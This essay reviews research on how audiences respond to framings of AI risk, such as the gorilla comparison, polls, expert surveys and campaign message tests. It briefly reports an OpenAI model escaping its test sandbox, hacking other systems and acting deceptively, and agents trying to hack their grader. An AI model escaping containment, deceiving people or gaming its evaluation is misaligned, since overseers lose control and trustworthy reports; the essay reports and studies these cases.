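The audience at Russell's TED talk laughed when he described the sadness in the gorillas' eyes, and Steven Bartlett told him that the reasoning made perfect sense. People evidently find the comparison easy to follow. Finding out whether it changes their beliefs about AI is harder, because that requires questioning people before and after they hear it, or comparing them with people who never heard it.

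Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the gorilla image alone. Researchers have instead tested how people respond to the second species argument, to essays and a talk about AI risk, and to descriptions that make AI sound like a person.

### Eleven arguments and 500 Americans

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Grace calls it a "small and scrappy poll" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, but it is the nearest thing to a direct test of the gorilla comparison on the public. Respondents gave their P(doom) for very advanced AI, read one argument, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5. They then gave their P(doom) again.

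Ten of the eleven arguments were the ones in the AI Impacts catalogue, including the second species argument. The other was a dummy, which Grace and Young introduced, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its text was only about AI contributing substantially to music production. If readers became more worried after reading it, they were presumably responding to something other than a reason for worry.

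In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding the dummy. The initial average was 24% and the median was 11%, so a minority must have given very high figures.

Those percentages mean that roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each of these 175 people had been equally likely to do either, a gap at least that wide would have appeared about one time in fifteen. The poll therefore leaves some doubt about whether reading an argument for AI risk raised people's estimates, and even more doubt about which argument raised them most.

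Some of the changes in respondents' answers were probably accidental. Respondents answered by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, and Grace points out that it is hard to hit the same number twice if you don't remember it. Those with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" making low answers look more acceptable. If so, the answer format may have affected people's stated P(doom) more than the argument did.

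The biggest increases followed three arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand: that people who gain much more power through AI may choose futures that others would consider catastrophic, that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies, and that events will move too fast for people to control. The second species argument ranked lower, as did two others about AI systems as powerful new agents. Three arguments ranked near the bottom with the dummy argument about music: that AI systems are poorly understood, that their impact will be large, and that they will intensify competition.

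Expert opinion came last, which surprised Grace because people often cite experts to justify concern about AI. A reader who commented on the post plausibly suggested that the text mentioned experts who give a substantial probability to human extinction, "e.g. 5%", which is reassuring to somebody who has just answered 11%. The low rank may therefore be a result of that one number and weak evidence of how much people trust experts.

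In these polls, Grace and Young may have tested the reasoning behind the gorilla comparison without mentioning or showing an ape to respondents. The summary of the second species argument in AI Impacts' catalogue refers to "other animal species" without naming any. The orangutan appears in a picture beside the summary, but the account of the polls doesn't say whether respondents saw it.

### How much the ranking can bear

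If Grace and Young divided the 500 people equally, about 45 read each argument, and nine people made up 20% of those readers. The standard error of a 20% share who raised their estimates, which measures how much the share would vary between samples, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 45), or about 6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such shares is more than 8 points.

With samples this small, chance alone would produce a ranking. If all eleven texts had the same effect, so that 20% of a very large audience would raise their estimates after reading any of them, then in samples of 45 the highest-scoring text would typically get close to 30% and the lowest close to 10%. A poll of this size would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a better argument from one that persuades 20% of its readers only if the better one persuaded nearly half.

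Combining arguments helps a little. The contrast Grace noticed, between human processes getting out of hand and bad new agents, involves about 135 readers on each side. But she noticed it after seeing the results, and people can find some pattern in almost any set of eleven results. The second species argument came out in the middle, but it could still be one of the most persuasive of the ten or one of the least.

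The dummy argument, that AI will change music, is more informative than the ranking. It came third from the bottom at raising P(doom) but third from the top at being "compelling". Respondents may simply have thought it a good argument for its own claim. The average rating for every argument, including this one, fell between 2 and 3. Calling an argument compelling is therefore poor evidence that it has made someone more worried. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their P(doom) from 26% to zero. The same caution applies to Bartlett's remark that Russell's reasoning made perfect sense.

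Counterarguments made a much clearer difference. In the first round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A split that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would happen by chance about one time in eighty. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. They attribute this change to the counterarguments, which is plausible, but they did not randomly assign people within a single round to see counterarguments or not, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed.

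If it is right, the setting in which people hear the gorilla comparison matters a great deal. A TED talk audience hears objections only if the speaker raises them. In a debate, an opponent can immediately reply that gorillas did not design humans. The polls don't show which audience ends up with the more accurate view, because a list of counterarguments with no replies is one-sided too. A commenter on the post suggested following each counterargument with a response. Readers' views might then depend more on the quality of the objections than on their existence.

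### Experts who see a tool and experts who see an agent

Most of the people in those polls had probably not spent long thinking about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who had worked on machine learning, studied it at graduate level or published research. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews.

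The answers fell into two clusters. People in the cluster Field calls "AI as controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field says this second group sees future AIs as more like species than tools.

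That description suggests why some experts find the gorilla comparison natural and others find it silly. Someone who regards AI as software may see no reason to fear that it will control people as people control gorillas. The agreement figures show how many experts hold the beliefs the comparison depends on, but not how many would accept the comparison itself, because none of the nine statements mentions a species. Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation, and 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals.

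Bostrom's joke about chimpanzees and the off switch is aimed at the belief that people can always turn AIs off, which 35% of the experts in Field's survey held. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, agreement averaged 1.3 among safety researchers, 2.7 in industry and 2.9 among academics. Of the experts who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

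Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Nearly two-thirds of the experts had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, or had heard only the name. The term refers to seeking things that are useful for almost any goal, as Russell's coffee-fetching machine does. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about such ideas, so their worry could easily explain their familiarity. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

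Field also tried to change the experts' minds. After rating the statements, each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Two of the passages were Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, and Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several technologies. A *WIRED* article that avoids existential risk served as a baseline. The fourth was Russell's *Myths and Moonshine*, which mainly compares AI with nuclear physics. Russell recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Although Russell named the gorilla problem, the survey tested a different comparison of his.

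Concern rose slightly overall, but not enough for Field to rule out chance. The very different texts produced similar responses, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have detected only a large difference between passages. Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but, as in the AI Impacts polls, a good rating did not come with a clear change of opinion.

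Some of the written comments suggest how such readers might answer the gorilla comparison. One expert wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal", meaning that a system can have plenty of one and none of the other. Ngo's point about the human drive to survive is similar. Another expert complained that the passage had no evidence, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field also cites interviews by Vael Gates in which machine-learning researchers preferred their colleagues' technical writing to more philosophical writing, so a story about gorillas probably suits them less than it suits a TED audience.

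The 111 experts are a small sample, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended, so their answers may reflect that group's views as much as the profession's.

### An evening at Harvard

A book talk in March 2026 appears to have changed more minds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case that sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

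The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this 20-point rise reflects a move of only one range, from 40–60% to the next one up. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. 29 people went up, 6 went down and 54 stayed in the same range.

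The size of the change depended strongly on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Unchanged | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
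| Everyone matched | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

(The last row includes one person who had heard nothing at all.)

Nine of the newcomers went up in their answers and none went down. Newcomers might change their answers more than other people because their opinions are less settled, but that would not explain why every change was upward. They also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. This is what one would expect if they had learned something that seemed important to them, whether or not it was true.

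No self-described expert raised their estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate points raised in the conversation, such as whether training on human writing makes language models easier to align. But only two experts lowered their estimates, so this explains very little. A simpler explanation is that the experts already knew the arguments.

Another problem is that participants reported their familiarity only after the event. Someone whose view had just changed might look back and decide they hadn't known much before, which would make the link between inexperience and persuasion look stronger than it was.

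The audience was far from typical. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event under the book's full title, which includes the words "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts polls, although the questions were worded differently. About 180 people came, and only half gave answers that the researchers could match. Those who left early or ignored the second survey may have been less impressed.

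Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study that measured his success. The paper discloses that he was the speaker, and anyone can check the arithmetic, but an independent researcher would have been a better judge. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to give him the answer he wants, even anonymously. Without a similar audience at a different talk, nobody can tell how much of the change came from his arguments.

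The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Soares opened his talk with razor crabs rather than apes. He asked the audience to imagine mad scientists who claim to be breeding incredibly intelligent crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first but should become concerned before the crabs start winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then showed headlines about AI models winning those medals.

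The animal in this story stands for the machine, so the audience can keep the role of the humans. The story also addresses an objection that the gorilla comparison invites. People breed the crabs, just as they train AI systems, but they can breed an animal without understanding its mind. Soares used the story to argue that developers grow AI systems without knowing what happens inside them.

Soares came closer to the second species argument when he described humans as going from "ten thousand people naked in the savannah" to nuclear weapons. He added that the savannah was a much harder starting point than the modern digital world. Bostrom's preface makes the same point about human ability, but Soares tells it from the winning species' side. The Tech's article mentions no gorillas or chimpanzees. Even if one came up during the hour, the survey could not separate its effect from that of the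 crabs, the book's title or the rest of the conversation.

### Describing AI as a being

The ape image invites people to think of AI as a rival creature. Critics often complain that such language misleads the public. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues tested a mild form of such language in an experiment, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited Americans online and gave them seven or eight pages of articles about AI, with 815 participants remaining after they excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

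The researchers prepared two versions of each article about language models. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They did the same with articles about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

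The wording made little difference. The researchers used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. With both technologies combined, the results on twelve of the thirteen measures, including whether humans could lose control, favoured the hypothesis that the two versions had the same effect. The result on the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

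A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society became much more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. They also lost confidence in safety testing, though the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. People can change their opinions of AI in a single sitting, but an article's content seems to affect them more than whether its author writes that a machine "thinks".

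Several pages of explicit warnings made this group of 97 people think worse of AI, but the result on loss of control, the question closest to the gorilla problem, was inconclusive. One of the statements used was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. A sentence about gorillas would have to be unusually effective to do better, although the warnings may have had a real effect that was too small to establish with so few people.

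This experiment also helps interpret Field's two clusters. Experts who think of AI as an agent tend to worry about it more, but Hou and colleagues changed the language used to describe AI and found no matching effect on the public's worry. Perhaps experts hold the agent view because of other beliefs about AI, which a change of vocabulary doesn't supply. Or perhaps a few pages are not enough to have an effect. The researchers say that small effects could build up as people meet the same language repeatedly.

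The gorilla comparison adds a claim that calling software "smart" does not, which is that greater intelligence brings power over others. Readers are also meant to picture themselves on the losing side. Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the claims the same in their two versions, so their result doesn't show that the comparison has no effect. But it does count against the idea that the comparison works only by making AI sound alive.

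### A trial of the ape image alone

A proper test would have to separate the gorillas from the argument. The simplest design has four groups, with people assigned at random:

| | No gorillas | Gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| **No argument** | A neutral passage about AI | The neutral passage and Bostrom's sentence about gorillas |
| **Second species argument** | The argument in plain words | The same argument, illustrated with gorillas |

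All four passages should be equally long and easy to read. Comparing the right-hand column with the left would show the effect of the gorilla image, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the argument. If the image had a large effect even without the argument, that would support Brock's complaint that listeners accept a picture in place of reasons. If it helped only alongside the argument, it would seem more like a good illustration.

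A single P(doom) estimate combines extinction with disempowerment, so the trial should include separate questions about whether people ought to be cautious, whether they would come to depend on the machines, and whether that dependence would end badly. The answers would show whether the gorilla comparison makes readers more cautious or just more certain of extinction.

Researchers could ask for the starting estimates a week earlier, among unrelated questions, so that people are less likely to remember and repeat their answers. They should ask again a month afterwards, because writers seem to like the gorilla comparison partly for being memorable, and a test on the same afternoon cannot measure whether people remember it. Half of each group could also read the objection that humans, unlike gorillas, get to design the more intelligent party. Given the AI Impacts polls, it would be surprising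 if reading the objection made no difference.

Such a trial would need far more people than the polls had. Suppose that 20% of readers raise their estimates without the gorilla image and 25% do so with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive, researchers would need about 2,180 people, half of whom would see the image. Testing whether the image works better with the argument than without it would take several times as many.

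A sample of that size is affordable on the kind of online platform that Hou and colleagues used, since the passages could be short. Experts would be much harder to recruit. The trial would need about 580 of them even to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 87 got past the reading passage. At that rate, a researcher would have to send more than 7,000 invitations.

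## How the image compares with other ways of presenting AI risk

The gorilla problem is one of several ways to present AI risk. Russell also tells the story of King Midas, Bostrom compares humanity to children playing with a bomb, and campaigners often talk about jobs instead of extinction. These approaches support different claims, so replacing one with another may change the argument. Campaign groups have tested several of them on the public, and extinction ranked last in two large tests of people's willingness to act.

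### Gorillas for power, Midas for goals

Russell follows the gorillas with King Midas because he fears a machine that is powerful and has the wrong goals. The gorillas show life under a more powerful species, but not why a machine would pursue goals its designers didn't intend. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because the wish was flawed and he got exactly what he asked for.

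Readers who know only the gorilla image can reply that engineers would simply tell the machine to be helpful, and those who know only the Midas story can reply that people would notice the mistake and change the instructions. Something similar happens in Ovid's version, where Midas repents and the god who granted the wish lets him wash it away in a river, whereas gorillas have nobody to appeal to. The social media software that Russell describes has a badly chosen goal but little power over its makers, who can rewrite it whenever they decide to.

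The Midas story also answers one common criticism better than the gorilla comparison does. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Russell quotes in his 2019 magazine article, complains that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. A comparison between two ape-like species is open to that complaint, because evolution gave both of them a drive to survive. The Midas story avoids it, because nobody in the story is trying to dominate anyone. Russell replies to Pinker, as in his coffee example, that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

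The roboticist Rodney Brooks questions the Midas story. He doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it, yet fail to understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that the program might understand this perfectly well, but if people left something they value out of its objective, damage to that thing would be "none of its concern". He compares the program to a self-driving car, which will go to whatever address its passenger chooses. Improving the car's driving won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

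This shows that a very intelligent machine could have a foolish goal, though not that developers will build one. Today's language models usually understand loosely worded requests, so a machine that grants wishes too literally may seem dated to people who use these models every day. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grader are a better modern example of the Midas problem. They probably failed to do what people wanted because they were pursuing a good score, not because they had misread the request.

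### Bombs, babies and signed statements

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares humans facing an intelligence explosion to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down gently and fetch an adult, but Bostrom imagines many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult. The children represent AI developers, who hardly appear in the gorilla comparison. With this image, Bostrom can show why one careful laboratory isn't enough, and it is relevant to the industry's present argument about whether companies can slow down together. The bomb is a poorer match for Bostrom's own hopes, since he thinks people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values.

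The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton offered a more hopeful picture at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

The comparison with a mother and her baby is a direct reply to the gorilla comparison, because it shows that greater intelligence doesn't settle whose interests come first. But evolution gave mothers their instincts, and nobody knows how to train such instincts reliably into a machine. The baby also has little control in Russell's sense. It can wake its mother at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. People in the baby's position would survive but lose much of their autonomy.

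In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no argument, so readers have to rely on the signatures and on their existing fear of pandemics and nuclear war.

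Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider this statement the most successful attempt so far to draw public attention to extinction. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when it came out, though from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on a 16-year-old's suicide that people connected with a chatbot. The researchers warn that search figures are volatile and don't necessarily predict whether people will act. The figures suggest that a famous person's warning can alarm readers without prompting them to look for anything to do about it.

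Appeals to experts came last in the AI Impacts polls, but they reached a much bigger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction went viral. Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. By Fortune's count, the episode was at least the fifth notable departure over safety or mass statement from leading AI labs since 2023.

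Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents AI risk by asking readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. A passenger can refuse to board without knowing how an aircraft might fail, and readers likewise don't need to understand AI to respond to the warning. The comparison also includes a probability, which the gorilla image lacks.

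But airlines have records of millions of flights, while Hubinger's 10% is a judgement about something that has never happened. Experts also disagree about what deserves the most attention. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers said they were most worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% chose malicious use and 9% chose misinformation. The other 97% didn't necessarily think extinction unlikely, because they were naming only their greatest worry. Still, a campaigner who says that experts are worried should be ready to say which experts are worried and what they are worried about.

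Writers also use ants to illustrate indifference and horses to illustrate workers replaced by machines. The table compares the framings most relevant to the gorilla problem.

| Framing | What it shows | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | A strong species can end up depending on a cleverer one | Greater cognitive ability would bring AI power too | Gorillas had no part in designing humans |
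| King Midas | Someone can get what they asked for and be ruined by it | People will leave something important out of a machine's goals | The danger can sound like a matter of careful wording |
| Children with a bomb | One careless person can endanger everyone | Developers are about as unprepared as the children | A bomb has no goals and can't be made helpful |
| The 2023 statement | Prominent people take extinction seriously | Their judgement on this is good | People know how a nuclear war would kill them, but not how AI would |
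| Expert warnings | Some insiders expect a disaster | The insiders are well informed and sincere | A probability can look like a measurement |
| Mother and baby | A more intelligent being can look after a less intelligent one | Developers can make a machine care | Good care is easy to mistake for control by the baby |
| Real incidents | AI systems already do harmful things nobody asked for | More capable systems could fail in similar ways | One vivid case doesn't show how often this happens |
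| Harm to jobs and children | AI already affects things people value | Concern about these harms will lead to broader safeguards | People may accept a remedy that does nothing about loss of control |

A writer can combine several of these. Russell's example of a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs already connects an ordinary job with the loss of autonomy. Voters seem receptive to that connection. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports a poll in which one of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI works against the working man's liberty and installs a rich elite. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Like the gorilla problem, the statement about liberty concerns who makes the decisions, although the threat is an elite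 instead of a machine.

### Eighteen messages in forced choices

The biggest American comparison of these subjects comes from the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages as similar in length as they could.

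The Seismic ranking used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample, so chance affected the Seismic ranking much less than the AI Impacts one.

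Forced choices also separate messages that people would otherwise rate about the same. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 3,500 times and people chose it as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, its score would be (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means people chose the message as best and as worst equally often.

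Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, with little difference between them, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. It ranked last or second to last in most groups and did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six themes.

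With only three messages in an average, one can change it a lot. One of the mental health messages, in which a user describes AI as "a good therapist" until it makes them doubt what is real, did so badly that without it the theme's average rose to zero. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the way a writer presents it, since messages about jobs and children did well whatever their wording. That conclusion is reasonable for jobs and children but harder to extend to extinction, because three short messages cannot represent all the ways of talking about it. A comparison with gorillas might do better or worse than a plain warning.

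A message that comes last may still have had an effect. If all four messages on the screen made somebody want to sign a petition, that person would still have to call one the least compelling. A MaxDiff test can show that people prefer the message about jobs, but not whether the message about extinction is better than saying nothing.

The researchers suggest three psychological reasons for the low score: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond weakly to dangers that they can't relate to their own experience. The gorilla image arguably avoids the first two problems, since it needn't mention anyone's death and readers can understand it without picturing a growth curve. It only partly deals with the third because, although gorillas are real and familiar, few people have a personal stake in what happens to them.

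Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI, and their own results only partly fit the explanation. Weapons of mass destruction are at least as strong a reminder of death as superintelligence, and few Americans have any experience of them. Messages about these weapons nevertheless did better than messages about mental health, which most people know at first hand. Perhaps people respond to a catastrophe when they already understand how it would happen. The researchers similarly argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved its audience because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

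### Tests that ask for something else

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, reached a partly different result. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, set out to close a "mobilization gap", in which people say they are concerned about AI but very few take part in campaigns. In March 2026 it ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

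The British and American studies agree about the bottom of the list but not the top, partly because they tested different subjects. The American study had no environmental theme, and the British one had none about children. The British trial was stronger in one respect, because it measured something people did as well as what they said they might do. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

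According to the forum post, events confirm the result. About 300 people attended the largest protest that the campaign group PauseAI had held, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes far less time than travelling to a protest, and people who live near a proposed data centre have an immediate reason to object to it.

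Warnings about extinction change what people believe, even if they rarely lead to action. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Critics of the gorilla comparison sometimes worry that it distracts from existing problems. These experiments suggest that it need not, although they did not test the comparison itself.

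A small pilot study by Noah Wilson is the closest thing to a test of an analogy. Participants spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on a story by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In the story, a child inherits an enormous company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% had become more supportive of federal regulation.

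Those shares are far higher than in the AI Impacts polls. Cotra's story may be better than the arguments in those polls, since it explains why people might fail to choose a trustworthy AI. But Wilson's participants themselves reported whether they had become more concerned, and some may have said yes to be polite.

Vividness seems to matter as well. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable victims raised it significantly more than those that gave statistics. Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and this accounted for the difference. The gorilla comparison usually concerns a whole species, which is closer to a statistic than to an identifiable victim. Bostrom named an individual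 ape, Kanzi, in his TED talk, but did not present him as a victim.

### Company heads and a real incident

The research firm Engagious used dial tests to study longer messages, one of which it changed. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, the first on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August.

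The script began with problems people already recognised, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and the need for regulation. In July, its argument for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. A listener who distrusts the heads of technology companies might suspect them of exaggerating the power of their own products.

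Before the August sessions, full details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. An OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox", the closed environment where its developers were testing it, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the company heads with a simple account of the incident. The firm said the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed to them like scaremongering.

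The groups were small, and Engagious reports neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. The firm also changed other parts of the script, acknowledging that the risk sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. People in the second round may have been responding to several improvements at once. News coverage is a less likely explanation, since most of them had not heard about Hugging Face beforehand.

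Even so, the result makes sense. In July, conservatives apparently doubted that machines would behave like that, not that a more powerful machine would be dangerous. A real incident could reduce that doubt in a way that a story about gorillas could not.

After hearing about Hugging Face, the participants also mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films leave people thinking of an AI takeover as something for superhero villains. But in the August groups, the films seem to have helped people recognise what they were hearing, perhaps because they heard about the real incident first.

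### A signature and a first page

Almost all these tests measure which message people prefer, how worried they become or what they are willing to do. None measures understanding. Someone could choose a message about jobs and sign the petition without learning why an AI system might be hard to control, and someone who fully understood the second species argument could still do nothing about it.

Stated willingness is also a poor guide to action. Messages about jobs ranked first in the Seismic study, but people in the foundation's focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Social Change Lab listed a similar risk in its proposal, that a message can work in an experiment and still fail to bring anyone into a campaign.

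Bostrom uses the gorilla comparison at the opening of a book, where it has to make the problem clear enough that readers want to continue. They have already picked up the book, and he has several hundred pages in which to supply the missing steps. A campaigner may have only a few seconds before asking for a signature. A poor result in a MaxDiff test would therefore be a reason to keep the comparison off a poster, but not to cut it from chapter 5 of Russell's book.

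Some campaign messages leave out even a short explanation of the risk. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began an advertising campaign about extinction. In *rcc's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. rcc argued that the emotional appeal only persuades people that human extinction would be bad, which they already thought. Another user replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone. A sentence about gorillas would help viewers who are new to that idea more than those who already know it, because it gives a reason, however incomplete, for connecting intelligence with danger.

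In a private meeting, a politician who hears that AI could cause human extinction can ask how it would happen and get an answer. The forum post about opening with extinction reports that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used extinction risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. But in April 2026 ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" among the public, and campaigners were turning to video creators to reach people who would never have such a meeting.

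The survey results may also be out of date. Seismic and Social Change Lab both finished their surveys before the Hugging Face incident and the argument over Coxon's warning. Axios reported in September that people outside the labs were hearing such warnings more as a safety alarm and less as a thought experiment. Extinction might still come last if somebody repeated the surveys today, but the old results cannot show that.

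### Should campaigners choose their message by polling?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks this kind of research is a bad way to choose arguments. He has long doubted the danger itself. In a 2019 article, Russell quotes him comparing concern about it to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", and replies that a better analogy would be moving everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

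In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI. He cites a British study, probably Social Change Lab's, in which warfare and the environment were more effective themes than extinction. Ng expects a flood of messages on those two themes and believes many will be one-sided. He argues that public opinion of data centres' effect on the environment is already far worse than the facts justify, and that some firms blame AI for layoffs that had other causes.

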